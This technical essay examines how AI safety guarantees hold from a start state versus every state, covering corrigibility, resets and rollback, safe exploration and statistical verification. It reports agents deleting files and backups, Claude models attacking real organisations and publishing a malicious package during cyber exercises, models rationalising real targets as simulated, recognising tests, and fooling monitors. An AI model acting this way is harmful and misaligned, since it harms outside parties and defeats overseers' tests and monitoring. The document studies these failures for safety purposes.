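Gillen's main objection is to the engineering process. Corrigibility is supposed to let developers keep testing a system, finding the causes of problems and fixing them until the system is safe. Gillen compares this to designing a cargo ship with tests only on a lake. The tests will reveal leaks and poor handling, which the builders can fix, but they won't show whether the ship can survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear. To predict that, the builders need a theory of how the ocean differs from the lake.

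For an AI system, the severe test would come after it had run large research projects, redesigned parts of itself and thought hard about its own aims. Gillen expects developers to fix the visible problems quickly and then have nothing to guide them to the most serious ones, which would remain. Their fixes may also hide evidence of those problems. If they train a model against examples of its own bad behaviour, the behaviour will disappear, but they will not know whether they have removed the cause or taught the model to pass their tests.

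An obvious response is for developers to give the system more freedom gradually, test it at every stage and read its written reasoning for signs of trouble. Gillen replies that a very capable system that had come to prefer not to be corrected could recognise the tests and pass them. Its reasoning might also contain no warning before the conditions changed. He agrees that finding each problem improves the odds somewhat, but thinks the benefit soon levels off.

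He considers this route almost certain to fail with present methods. He reached this estimate by imagining flaws that would pass every available test and cause trouble later, and he admits that this can overstate the risk by turning up many implausible flaws. The argument that lake tests are not enough is much stronger than the estimate.

Max Harms relied on the basin idea in a proposal to make corrigibility an AI system's only goal. He expected an almost corrigible system to help its creators make it fully corrigible. Harms still favours the goal, but after discussions with Gillen he now thinks the basin picture makes the process look easier than it is likely to be.

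Two designs can behave similarly but be built very differently. Suppose that a certain kind of neural network can come close to perfect corrigibility but never reach it. Any further improvement would then require a different architecture, and so an almost entirely new mind. Even if the old agent sincerely helps to build it, the new one could be much less corrigible. A ball rolls to the bottom of a basin in small, continuous movements, but developers often make large changes between versions. Christiano allows for this in principle in his ravine analogy, where he says that systems stay on course only if they do not jump to a completely different part of the landscape.

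Christiano also accepts that learned corrigibility is not enough to protect against reliability failures, in which an agent behaves well in training but badly on an unusual input. He suggests adversarial training, which means searching for such inputs and training the agent on them. The argument for recovery still has a gap, because one such failure could cause irreversible harm before anyone could correct the agent.

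### The overseer's own mistakes

In Dijkstra's ring, the definition of a legitimate state is fixed. A corrigible agent instead moves towards what its overseer wants, and the overseer may be wrong. Wei Dai (2022), in *A broad basin of attraction around human values?*, gives examples of people who put too much weight on a current ideology, avoid arguments against their moral beliefs, or prefer advisers who agree with them. An agent that served such a person perfectly could help make their errors permanent.

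The conclusion that the person and the agent together will end up with good values therefore depends on a second basin, around the values people would hold if they were not mistaken. But if that basin exists, it would also help an AI system that tried to learn human values directly and got them slightly wrong. Christiano's argument would then give less reason to prefer corrigibility to that approach.

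One reply to Wei Dai is that the basin may be wide in some directions and narrow in others. People with good methods for finding errors in their own thinking can correct many mistaken beliefs, including some about values, but may not recover if the methods themselves are bad. Another reply is that a corrigible agent at least leaves the question of human values open, while one that acts on its best guess about them might make that guess permanent. Wei Dai doubts that corrigibility is safer in this respect. Developers might be able to inspect the values a system had learned and notice errors in them, whereas an overseer who dislikes criticism may never ask a corrigible agent to look for mistakes.

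## Resets and reversible actions

A reset returns an agent to a known starting state. The agent may reset itself, or someone else may reset it from outside, which still works when the agent's own judgement has failed. If a reset is always possible, a safety guarantee that holds only from the starting state may seem enough, because every episode begins in a state the guarantee covers, and a reset can return the agent to such a state from anywhere else.

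The file-maintenance company could rely on this argument. Before each job, it would copy the file store and open a new session with ordinary permissions. If the job went wrong, it would discard the session and restore the copy. Lost would no longer be final, and the 40% risk from Elevated would matter much less. Much of the theory of learning agents relies on the same idea. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, note that guarantees for trial-and-error learning typically assume either that no action has irreversible effects or that the agent starts each episode afresh.

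The argument has four premises:

1. A reset is available from every state the agent can reach.
2. The agent or someone else triggers it in time.
3. It restores everything that matters, including effects outside the system.
4. The agent's errors cannot disable it.

Even if all four hold, each new episode can still fail. If the chance of failure is at most $\delta$ per episode, the chance of at least one failure in $N$ episodes is at most $N\delta$. For the careless policy, which fails in 0.8% of jobs, this bound is 80% over 100 jobs, and the actual chance is 55% if the jobs are independent. To keep the chance of any failure in 1,000 jobs below 1%, the company would need a policy that fails at most once in 100,000 jobs.

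If each reset has a probability of at most $\rho$ of leaving the agent somewhere other than the start, the chance that anything goes wrong in $N$ episodes is at most $N(\delta+\rho)$, because the first problem must be either a faulty reset or a failure in an episode that began properly. If resets fail once in 1,000 tries, this bound reaches 1% after ten episodes, even if the agent never fails in an episode that begins properly.

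### A way back from every state

Computation tree logic, a formal language for describing how a system may behave over time, can express the first premise as

$$\text{AG EF reset}.$$

AG means "at every moment of every possible trajectory", and EF means "some trajectory from here eventually reaches". The formula therefore requires that from every reachable state, some path leads to a reset. Tripakis (2019), in *Formal Specification*, gives "it is possible to recover from any fault" as an example of this kind of property. The original file-maintenance agent lacks the property because no transition leads out of Lost. The agent has the property if the company can restore its files from a copy.

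The reset argument still needs a guarantee that covers every reachable state, but the guarantee is about getting back from that state rather than avoiding harm in it. That can be a good exchange because a company can build and test one backup system and use it with every agent, whereas it may struggle to predict how any particular agent will behave in an unusual state.

However, the formula requires only that a path to the reset exist. Lecture slides from the Institute for Applied Information Processing and Communications (2023) illustrate this with a system that can either stay in one state or move to another. If the second state is the reset, AG EF reset holds because the move is always available, yet a system that stays in the first state forever never resets. The Cambridge computer scientist Mike Gordon proves that no requirement on individual trajectories, in the usual logic for stating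 them, can express the same property. If an engineer removes the option to move, the remaining trajectories still meet any requirement that all the old ones met, because they were among the old ones, but a reset is now impossible.

Checking the formula on a model of the agent's actual policy gives better evidence of whether the agent will take a path to a reset, not only whether one exists. If the formula holds and the model has finitely many states, there is some number of steps $n$ within which the agent resets with probability at least $c > 0$ from any state. The chance that it has still not reset after $kn$ steps is at most $(1-c)^k$, which approaches zero as $k$ grows, though it may do so slowly. If the chance of resetting is one in 1,000 in every ten steps, the agent takes about 10,000 steps on average to reset.

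### Triggering the reset in time

Many real resets have a deadline. *NaSh* (2025), a design for a command line that uses a language model, notes that some online services may let a client undo a request only for a limited time, and others may undo an action without refunding the payment. It proposes that every request return the conditions for undoing it. If one service calls several others, the earliest of their deadlines would apply to the whole request.

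Someone also has to notice that a reset is needed. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) studied 290 public reports of coding agents misusing their access to files. In 68% of the harm reports that described the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had happened. Users did better, noticing at once in 83% of the reports that covered their awareness, only later in 10%, and not at all in 8%. People seldom report harm that nobody notices, so the true share of unnoticed harm may be higher. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) found that agents acknowledged no risk in 97% of their unsafe actions, and that 75% of those actions were irreversible.

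Zhong and colleagues then tested what an agent does when it can easily undo its changes. Their filesystem, YoloFS, holds all of an agent's changes in a separate area until the user accepts them. After each command it lists the files that changed, and the agent can return to an earlier snapshot. They gave Claude Code, a coding agent, 11 routine tasks in which a command did hidden damage, such as a code checker that deleted source files. Nobody told the agent to look for damage. It noticed the damage and went back in eight tasks, and accepted the changes in the other three. In one of those three, a script copied the source code to a new folder and then deleted the original, and the agent took this to be a normal part of deployment.

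The user could still have rejected the changes that the agent accepted, which is a reason to let more than one party trigger a reset. Without YoloFS, the same agent did the damage in ten of the eleven tasks and asked the user first in the other.

Other systems also let the agent decide when to roll back. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) gives an agent a rollback tool and tells it to use it when, for instance, it is repeating itself or now believes an earlier assumption was wrong. An agent that is confidently wrong has no reason to use the tool. Rollback speed is rarely the problem. *Cordon* (2026), which groups an agent's actions into transactions, reports a median of 4.17 milliseconds to undo a transaction.

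### What a reset restores

*Revisable by Design* (2026) points out that an operator can always cut an agent's context back to an earlier point, because the context is only data, but can only partly undo changes to the outside world. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for restoring the world exactly. There must be a complete record of the earlier state. Whoever wants to restore it must already have the authority to do so without another person's help. And no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the changed state.

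A backup alone meets only the first of these conditions. If an agent publishes a password, restoring the old files doesn't make anyone forget it. In Zhong and colleagues' reports, 40% of the harms whose outcome was known were partly or wholly unrecoverable. Waghmare and Sufi drafted ratings for 536 tools that agents can call. Of the 203 tools outside the most harmless class, they put 115 in the least reversible class. These ratings are uncertain. When Sufi later reviewed a sample, mostly by approving suggestions from an AI system, only 75 of 148 ratings matched the draft, and 67 of the other 73 were less favourable.

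Many actions can be undone only if the system prepares before the agent acts. For example, a deleted database can't be rebuilt unless the information in it was saved first. *CoAgent* (2026) therefore divides each tool into three parts, which save what an undo would need, carry out the action, and reverse it. Some actions, such as sending an email or making a payment, can't be reversed, so the system delays them until all agents ahead of the agent taking the action in the queue have committed their work and can no longer cause a conflict.

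When an agent can't restore the exact earlier state, it may be able to compensate for what it did. *POLAR* (2026) describes two examples. SagaLLM plans a compensating action for each step of a task in advance and, after a failure, carries out these actions in reverse order. STRATUS has a separate undo agent that keeps a list of completed actions. Compensation may not undo every effect of an action, as when a customer gets a refund after going without the money for a week.

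A reset can also do harm by restoring too much. Waghmare and Sufi simulated a colleague who edits a file after an agent has changed it. Restoring the whole file from a snapshot brought back the original text and erased the colleague's work. A method that merged the versions kept the colleague's edits when they were in a different paragraph, but left overlapping edits unresolved. Deleting a database table that the agent had created also removed a row someone else had since added. The database then looked exactly as it had before the agent acted, so a check against that state would have found nothing wrong.

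*AgentRewind* (2026) restores the agent's context and environment together, but lets the agent keep information from previous attempts. This is sensible, because an agent that remembers nothing is as likely as before to make the same mistake. But the transcript is part of the state, so an agent that remembers a failed attempt is not back at the start, and a guarantee from the start doesn't automatically cover it.

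### Protecting the reset from the agent

At PocketOS, an AI coding agent mistakenly deleted the database and its backups together, so the company could not use those backups to reset. According to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*, the cloud provider did not ask for confirmation first. Before the deletion, a reset was possible from most states, but the system could still reach a state from which it was not. AG EF reset was therefore false even while the backups existed.

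Ordinary tools for undoing changes often have the same weakness. Zhong and colleagues note that Git, the standard program for tracking versions of code, keeps its history in a folder that an agent can delete like any other. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a coding agent with a log for undoing changes to files. The log covers only changes the agent made through its own file tools, and its working copy keeps only the last 50. To cover more changes, the system also takes snapshots in a separate repository.

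YoloFS puts the reset beyond the agent's control. Every command runs inside the filesystem, and the operating system blocks the agent if it tries to make changes final or alter its own access rules. This protects files on one machine but not a remote database that the agent can reach over the network. Few systems offer anything comparable for long-running agents. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, calls rollback the rarest capability it examined and reports that the ability to undo outside effects is even rarer.

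### Exploring only where return is likely

If a reset isn't available from every state, an agent can try to stay in the states where it is available. Roboticists have worked on this because a learning robot has to explore and may not be able to undo some of what it tries. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, note that most exploration algorithms assume that the agent can get from any state to any other, which isn't true of a helicopter once it has crashed.

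They let the agent explore until an operator recalls it at a random time $T$. An exploration policy is acceptable if there is a return policy such that

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\Pr(\text{return to } s_0 \mid s_T)\right] \ge p,$$

where $s_T$ is the agent's state at the recall and $p$ is the required probability of getting home. The expectation also covers the agent's uncertainty about its environment. This is a start-relative guarantee about returning. With $p = 0.98$, the agent may be stuck for good in 2% of recalls, provided it is certain to return in the rest.

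Suppose an agent can enter an area that has exactly one way back, either an upper or a lower route, and it considers the two equally likely. It knows that a return path exists but not which one to take, so it may fail to return. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore require a single return plan that works with high probability across all the possibilities. Deciding whether any policy meets this requirement is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient general method is known. Their algorithm uses a stricter condition that is easier to check. It first finds the best return policy, then solves a constrained Markov decision process in which the agent explores as much as the return condition allows.

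They simulated a rover on a map of a real area of Mars, 2 km by 1 km. The rover could descend slopes of up to 45° but climb only 5°, so a crater could trap it. The table shows how much the rover learned about the terrain in 15,000 steps, measured by the reduction in its uncertainty.

| Required probability of return | Reduction in uncertainty |
|---|---|
| None | 3,214 |
| 98% | 7,680 |
| 90% | 12,660 |
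| 70% | 35,975 |

The rover with no return requirement soon got stuck in a crater, so it learned the least. A rover that planned as if the terrain would exactly match its average expectation did equally badly, even with a 98% return requirement.

Being able to return does not make a route safe. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) tested avoiding unsafe moves and being able to return as separate requirements, at the same coordinates. A rover that avoided unsafe moves but ignored the way back soon reached a place with no safe path to its next target. When the rover checked only whether it could return, it treated every place as reachable, including those with no safe route. The method that combined both requirements explored over 80% of the area it could safely reach.

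### Learning how to reset

Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017), in *Leave no Trace*, train an agent to undo its task as well as do it. A forward policy attempts the task, and a reset policy learns to bring the agent back to its starting states. The reset policy also has a veto. It estimates a value $Q_{\text{reset}}(s,a)$ for each action that the forward policy proposes, and the agent may take the action only if

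$$Q_{\text{reset}}(s,a) > Q_{\min}.$$

If a successful reset earns a reward of 1 and everything else earns 0, this value is the probability that the reset will succeed after the action. When the value is too low, the reset policy takes over immediately. The test applies to each state the agent visits, unlike Moldovan and Abbeel's average. If the reset policy fails several times in a row, a person resets the robot by hand.

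In a small grid world, raising $Q_{\min}$ from 0 to 0.4 reduced manual resets by 78% without slowing the agent down. A simulated arm pushing a puck reached the same reward as with ordinary training after half as many manual resets, though it took somewhat longer. For a simulated running robot on a cliff, manual resets fell to about a tenth, and the final reward was higher because the robot spent less time stuck after a fall.

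Resets also affect what an agent learns. In another test, agents had to swing a ball into a cup. The agent without resets kept the ball in the cup after catching it, so it got no more practice at catching and failed when the ball started out hanging below the cup. The agent with a reset policy kept returning to the start and learned the task.

Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge that an agent cannot learn to avoid a dangerous state until it has visited that state or a similar one. Their method is therefore suited to mistakes that a person can fix with some effort or expense. It also treats all manual resets as equally bad, whether the robot has broken a glass or pushed a block out of reach. *Learning to Undo* (2025) gives the agent an explicit rollback operation and reports over 99% fewer catastrophic failures in two benchmark environments. It leaves real-world equivalents of that operation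 to future work.

### Asking for help when mistakes are permanent

An agent cannot reset after some mistakes. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a problem called "Heaven or Hell", in which an agent must choose between two actions it has never tried. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. Without another source of information, the agent can find out which is which only by trying one, and the choice is permanent, so it cannot guarantee a good result.

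Some earlier work avoided the problem by comparing the agent with a good policy from the states the agent had reached. In Hell all actions are equally bad, so an agent that has gone there counts as making the best possible choices. Plaut and colleagues instead compare complete runs by the agent and a mentor from the same start. The start-relative standard is more demanding here, because a guarantee that an agent will do its best from its current state doesn't limit how it got there.

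Their agent can ask the mentor what to do before it acts. It goes ahead with a planned action only if the mentor has already shown it that action in a similar state, and otherwise asks. This relies on an assumption they call local generalisation. Let $\mu(s,a)$ be the probability of avoiding catastrophe after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $\pi^m$ the mentor's policy. Then, for any two states $s$ and $s'$,

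$$|\mu(s,\pi^m(s)) - \mu(s,\pi^m(s'))| \le L\,\lVert s-s'\rVert.$$

Copying what the mentor did in a similar state is therefore nearly as safe as asking again, and $L$ determines how quickly this stops being true as the states become less alike.

If the mentor's policy also belongs to a class simple enough to learn, the total extra risk of catastrophe compared with the mentor and the share of steps on which the agent has to ask the mentor both approach zero as the number of steps $T$ grows. The number of questions may still be large, because it grows in proportion to $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$, where $n$ is the number of dimensions needed to describe a state. Ignoring constant factors, a million steps would require about 32,000 questions with one dimension and 530,000 with ten.

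The 2024 paper proves that, without the assumption that the mentor's policy is learnable, an agent that rarely asks for help is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor never would. With or without that assumption, the agent must be able to recognise unfamiliar situations, since a file-maintenance agent that mistakes Elevated for Normal will not ask for help.

### Which state to return to

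Instead of requiring a way back, a designer can penalise an agent for changing its surroundings. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract such a penalty from the reward at every step:

$$r(s_t,a_t) - \beta\,d(s_{t+1};\,s'_{t+1}).$$

Here $s'_{t+1}$ is a baseline state, $d$ measures how far the agent's state departs from it, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. A simple choice for $d$ is the difficulty of returning to the baseline, but this reaches its maximum after any irreversible change, so the penalty for breaking a hundred vases is the same as for breaking one. Krakovna and colleagues prefer to measure how much harder it has become, on average, to reach every other state. The choice of baseline determines whether the agent has a reason to undo its own earlier damage.

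If the baseline is the starting state, the agent has a reason to reverse any change it can, including changes that people wanted. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' simulations, an agent walks through a restaurant where a conveyor belt is carrying a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer. The agent takes the dish off the belt because the starting state can't be restored once the customer has eaten the sushi. Erasing a colleague's later work with a reset is the same mistake.

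The baseline can instead be the world as if the agent had never acted. The agent then leaves the sushi alone and still has a reason to repair its own damage, but it may also undo its own good work. In another simulation, the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt before the vase falls and breaks. The vase would have broken without the agent, so an intact vase counts as a departure from the baseline, and the agent puts it back on the belt after collecting the reward. This happens only if the penalty counts the rescue as a change, and a version that penalised only irreversible losses did not produce this behaviour.

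The third baseline is the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing at the last step only. Each change then counts once, when the agent makes it, which removes the reason to put the vase back but also the reason to repair anything. If a file-maintenance agent deletes a folder and notices the mistake a minute later, the folder is missing from the baseline too, so restoring it does not reduce the penalty. A one-step comparison would also miss delayed effects, such as a vase that breaks some time after the agent puts it on the belt, so Krakovna and colleagues compare how the future would unfold from both states.

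Doing nothing may be a poor baseline for judging an agent's side effects. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving on a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment would lead to a crash. Under this baseline, the agent isn't penalized for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it anyway. Comparing the agent's actions with continuing to follow the road would fix this, but the designer has to find a suitable default for each task.

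A designer who uses the one-step baseline and still wants repairs can reward them as part of the task. The reward for restoring a folder must be smaller than the penalty for deleting it, or the agent could increase its total reward by deleting folders and restoring them.

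## What evidence would verify each kind of guarantee

An operator can check a start-relative guarantee by running the agent many times from its ordinary starting states and counting the failures. Those runs provide little evidence about states the agent rarely visits. To check an every-state guarantee, the operator needs runs that begin in those states, or a proof that covers them.

### Counting failures from the start

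Suppose a company promises that its agent fails in at most 1% of jobs. It draws jobs at random from the real starting distribution, runs them independently and sees no failures. If the true failure probability is $p$, the chance of $n$ clean jobs is $(1-p)^n$. The company wants this chance to be at most 5% whenever the promise is false, and the hardest case is an agent right at the limit. It therefore needs

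$$0.99^n \le 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99} = 298.07.$$

If 299 jobs run without a failure, they support a failure rate of at most 1% with 95% confidence. For a small limit $\delta$, the number of jobs needed is roughly $3/\delta$, so a limit of one failure in 100,000 jobs requires about 300,000 jobs without a failure.

The 95% means that an agent that breaks the limit passes the test at most one time in 20. An agent that passes may still have less than a 95% chance of being safe. If a developer tests 14 versions, each just over the limit, there is about a 51% chance that at least one passes.

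An agent can also fail the test while keeping the promise. The careless file-maintenance policy fails in 0.8% of jobs, which is within the 1% limit, but it has only a 9% chance of completing 299 jobs without a failure. A test that allows one failure in 473 jobs gives the same confidence. The company would need about 14,000 jobs to give the careless policy an 80% chance of passing, because the test would have to distinguish a 0.8% failure rate from a 1% rate.

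Verifying a limit on average cost can take far more data, because a few episodes with very high costs may dominate the average. If each episode's cost lies between 0 and $C$, Hoeffding's inequality gives 95% confidence that the true average is at most $C\sqrt{\ln 20/(2n)}$ above the average of $n$ sampled episodes. When a job can lose up to 48,000 files, reducing this margin to one file takes about 3.5 billion jobs. Knowing more about how the losses vary would reduce that number.

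### The assumption hidden in every start

These calculations assume that the test jobs come from the same distribution as the real ones. But a starting state includes facts that testers take for granted and so don't vary, such as whether the agent has an internet connection.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) describes what happened when such a fact was wrong. Anthropic had been testing its Claude models on exercises in which a model must break into a fictional company's system and retrieve hidden data. The prompt told the model that it was in a simulation and had no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the firm that built the exercises. A review of 141,006 runs found six in which a model had broken into the systems of real organisations. In September Anthropic added a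 fourth incident, which brought the total to seven runs.

| Model | What it did | How it treated signs that the targets were real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target | Recognised that the company was real, but assumed it was part of the exercise |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry of Python software, which 15 outside systems installed | Explained them away as features of the simulation |
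| An internal research model | Lost contact with its target and broke into an unrelated system nearby | Took the internet for a replica, then recognised a real company and stopped |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Tried eight times to abort the task, and attacked outside systems | Treated the systems as part of the exercise |

A million clean runs in properly sealed exercises would support the promise that a model in a sealed exercise will not harm outsiders, but they would provide no evidence about a model that has an outside connection. In these incidents the exercises were not actually sealed, so the models began in a state that the promise didn't cover.

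In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It changed its assessment in September, after a closer study found that the models had interpreted the evidence in ways that favoured continuing and had pursued the task recklessly. Sealing the exercises restores the premise of the start-relative guarantee, but doesn't change how the models behave when that premise is false.

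Testers can find such behaviour quickly by starting runs in the unusual condition. In a separate test, the UK government's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took actions outside the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. In Anthropic's July review the corresponding figure was about one run in 23,500, so a random sample of 299 would have contained at least one of the six runs only about 1.3% of the time. The two rates don't measure the same risk, because they come from different tasks and Anthropic's total covers every run in which a connection was thought possible.

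The number of runs can also overstate the evidence. All four Opus 4.7 runs used the same exercise, with the same unlucky choice of company name, so they provide four observations of how the model behaves in that exercise but only one of how often exercises go wrong in this way.

Testers also cannot count failures that nobody notices. Anthropic's first search missed the transcripts that contained the fourth incident. One of its monitors would have flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the targets as simulated. The monitor flagged about half when the reasoning was removed. If a monitor detects a failure with probability $r$, clean runs limit only the product $rp$. With a monitor that misses half of all failures, testers therefore need 598 clean jobs instead of 299.

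### Rare states

If the agent visits a state about once in 10,000 episodes, a batch of 299 episodes has about a 3% chance of including it. Observing 299 visits, enough to support a 1% limit on the risk from that state, takes about three million episodes, or just 299 if the operator can start the agent there.

Starting runs in Elevated saves even more runs when the agent behaves badly there. The careless policy fails from Elevated 40% of the time, so six runs that begin there have a 95% chance of including at least one failure. It takes 373 jobs from Start to have the same chance.

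Starting test runs in rare states can also help verify a strict limit on failures from the normal start. Suppose every failure passes through one rare state, and the limit is one failure in 100,000 jobs. If 2,995 ordinary jobs never reach that state, the operator can be 95% confident that the chance of reaching it is at most 0.1%. If 299 runs that begin there have no failures, the operator can be 95% confident that the chance of failing from it is at most 1%. Multiplying the two bounds gives one in 100,000 with 90% confidence, from about 3,300 runs instead of 300,000. The calculation is invalid if the system can also fail by a route nobody has thought of.

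### Placing an agent in a chosen state

The operator first needs a way to put the agent in the state being tested. With a language model, a tester can cut a recorded transcript at any point and let the model continue, but the state also includes files, permissions and outside services. When Anthropic replayed its incidents over several turns, another Claude model had to invent the tools' replies. Anthropic warns that these replies and its edits to the transcripts could not reproduce the original environments perfectly.

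Leaving out part of the transcript can greatly change a test's result. Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the tool outputs from the PyPI incident one at a time, and they judged 79% of them to come from real systems. During the incident itself, the model clearly recognised signs of the real internet in its written reasoning in only about 1% of cases. A test that supplied the outputs without the history would have suggested that the model could easily tell it was dealing with real systems.

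The operator also needs a list of states, or a distribution to draw them from. Some states can come from logs and past incidents, and engineers can add others by making each assumption about the start false. The list will still have gaps. For example, before the incidents, Anthropic had never run a test with an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within its scope. Its tests before each release now include one.

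Finally, there must be some reason to think the tested states are realistic. A tester can construct a situation that could never arise, or one that is already doomed, such as Queued. A model may also recognise that it is being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites Anthropic's finding that in 43% of audit transcripts, Claude Mythos 5.2 internally treated the situation as a test and let this affect a substantive choice, compared with 32% for the earlier Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little indication of how this changed the model's behaviour. If 43% of 299 clean runs were uninformative for this reason, the other 170 would support a limit of only about 1.7%.

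Awareness of a test doesn't always make a model behave better. In Anthropic's simulated versions of the incidents, every model that did severe harm had stated that at least part of the situation was fake, which was true. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recommend counting bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. They built simulations of the UK institute's test and found that Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for concluding that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results.

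### Averages over states and searches for the worst

Given a list of states, the test that takes the least compute is to draw states at random and run the agent once from each. If 299 such runs produce no failures, the average failure probability over the list is at most 1%, with 95% confidence. This is only another start-relative guarantee, with the list as its starting distribution. If the agent always fails from five states in a list of 1,000, the test could still find no failures 22% of the time.

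Anthropic's replays show how much the choice of state can matter. Anthropic placed Claude Opus 5 at one decision point from each of three incidents and sampled its next turn. Opus 5 always declined to proceed in the Mythos 5 transcript, declined about half the time in the Opus 4.7 transcript, and almost never declined in the research model's transcript.

To support a 1% limit on the failure rate from each of 1,000 states, the operator can run the agent 299 times from each state, or 299,000 times in total, and accept the guarantee only if no run fails. If even one state is over the limit, the test has at most a 5% chance of passing. If the operator instead discards the states that fail and certifies the rest, each state over the limit has its own chance of being certified by mistake, so keeping the overall chance of a mistake at 5% takes up to 986 runs per state.

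An adversarial search concentrates on situations where failure seems most likely. A person, an optimiser or another language model repeatedly changes the situation and keeps the changes that make the agent behave worse. If the guarantee allows no failures, one genuine failure from a state in the named set refutes it. If it allows a 1% failure rate, the searcher should run the agent again from the state where it failed, because a search over many states will find some failures by chance. Two failures in 20 fresh runs would be enough, since an agent with a 1% failure rate would produce at least two less than 2% of the time.

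Anthropic used this kind of search for its simulated incidents, in which an automated auditor tried to draw out bad behaviour. In 150 runs, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action 82% of the time, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. These rates are strong evidence against any promise that the models are safe throughout such situations. But they are poor estimates of how often the models do harm in ordinary use, because the auditor adapts to the model and nobody knows how often comparable conditions arise.

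A search that finds no failures doesn't bound the failure probability from the worst state unless the operator knows how reliably the search finds failures. The operator can partly measure this by planting known faults and counting how many the search finds, but the result applies only to faults that resemble the planted ones.

### Proofs that cover every state in a set

Testing every state individually is impractical when there are a trillion of them. A proof can cover them all if the operator has a model of how the system moves between states. One kind of proof uses an inductive invariant, which is a set of states. Like a robustly invariant set, it contains no failure state and no transition leads out of it. It must also contain every state from which the guarantee is meant to hold. For the careful file-maintenance policy, the proof consists of checking the five transitions from Start,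 Normal, Elevated and Done, and it holds for jobs of any length.

Some true safety claims must be strengthened before they are inductive. Suppose the designers believe that Elevated never occurs, and want to prove that the careless policy never reaches Lost from Start. The claim is true in their model, but "every state except Lost" is not an inductive invariant, because Queued leads to Lost. They have to remove Queued, and then Elevated, which can lead to Queued. The remaining set of Start, Normal and Done is an inductive invariant, and a reader can see that it leaves out Elevated.

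A barrier certificate describes such a set with a function, such as the braking car's stopping margin. When transitions are random, a certificate can give a bound on the probability of failure that depends on the starting state. Let $B$ be a function that is never negative and is at least 1 in every failure state. Suppose also that from every state $s$ outside the failure set,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[B(s_{t+1}) \mid s_t = s\right] \le B(s).$$

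Then the probability of ever failing from $s$ is at most $B(s)$. If each run stops at its first failure, the average value of $B$ over all runs never rises, so after any number of steps it is at most $B(s)$. The value of $B$ is at least 1 for runs that have failed and at least 0 for the others, so the share of runs that have failed cannot exceed $B(s)$.

Suppose a company keeps $x$ copies of an important file. Each night its storage system either gains a copy, with probability 2/3, or loses one, with probability 1/3, and failure means having no copies left. The function $B(x) = 2^{-x}$ equals 1 at failure, and it meets the condition exactly, because

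$$\tfrac{2}{3}\,2^{-(x+1)} + \tfrac{1}{3}\,2^{-(x-1)} = 2^{-x}.$$

| Copies now | Bound on the probability of ever losing the file |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% |
| 7 | 0.8% |
| 3 | 12.5% |
| 1 | 50% |

One certificate therefore supports both kinds of promise. A company that begins with ten copies can promise a risk of at most 0.1% from the start and at most 1% from every state with seven or more copies. The certificate also gives a bound when only three copies are left, though a much weaker one. Baheri and Wei computed bounds of this type from agent logs, for a limited number of steps and with an allowance for sampling error.

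The proof's guarantee depends on the accuracy of its model. If the chance of losing a copy is really 40% a night, the risk from ten copies is 1.7%, about 18 times the promised figure. If it is 50% or more, the company is certain to lose the file eventually. The operator therefore needs data on how often the system loses a single copy, which happens every few nights, rather than on the rare loss of all copies. There is no comparable number to measure for a language-model agent, because nobody can write down how it would behave after every possible transcript. A proof about a safety filter avoids this problem.

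### Tests of recovery and reset

A recovery claim needs a set of states to return from, a region to return to, and a deadline. Without a deadline, no test can refute the claim, because an agent that hasn't returned might still do so later. Suppose the claim is that a file-maintenance agent in Elevated returns to Normal within five actions at least 99% of the time. The operator can test this by starting 299 runs in Elevated and counting any late return as a failure. The operator should also count a run as a failure if it does irreversible damage on the way, and watch for a while after each return to check that the agent stays in Normal.

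A single observed recovery is weak evidence. In July Anthropic was somewhat encouraged that the internal research model had stopped on its own once it recognised a real company. When Anthropic later replayed the transcript from that point, the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays. If each further block of ten actions had an independent 5.5% chance of ending the attack, the model would have a 43% chance of stopping within 100 actions and a 94% chance within 500. But if the model tends to make the same decision each time, it might never stop. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

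A reset claim needs tests that begin in damaged states. Restoring a healthy file store every night shows only that the restore command works when nothing is damaged. The operator should also test it after deleting everything the agent has permission to delete, after interrupting an operation halfway, and while the agent is still running. If 299 restores from randomly drawn damaged states all succeed, the operator can be 95% confident that the chance of a faulty reset from those states is at most 1%, provided that the tests don't all depend on one component, such as a password that may expire.

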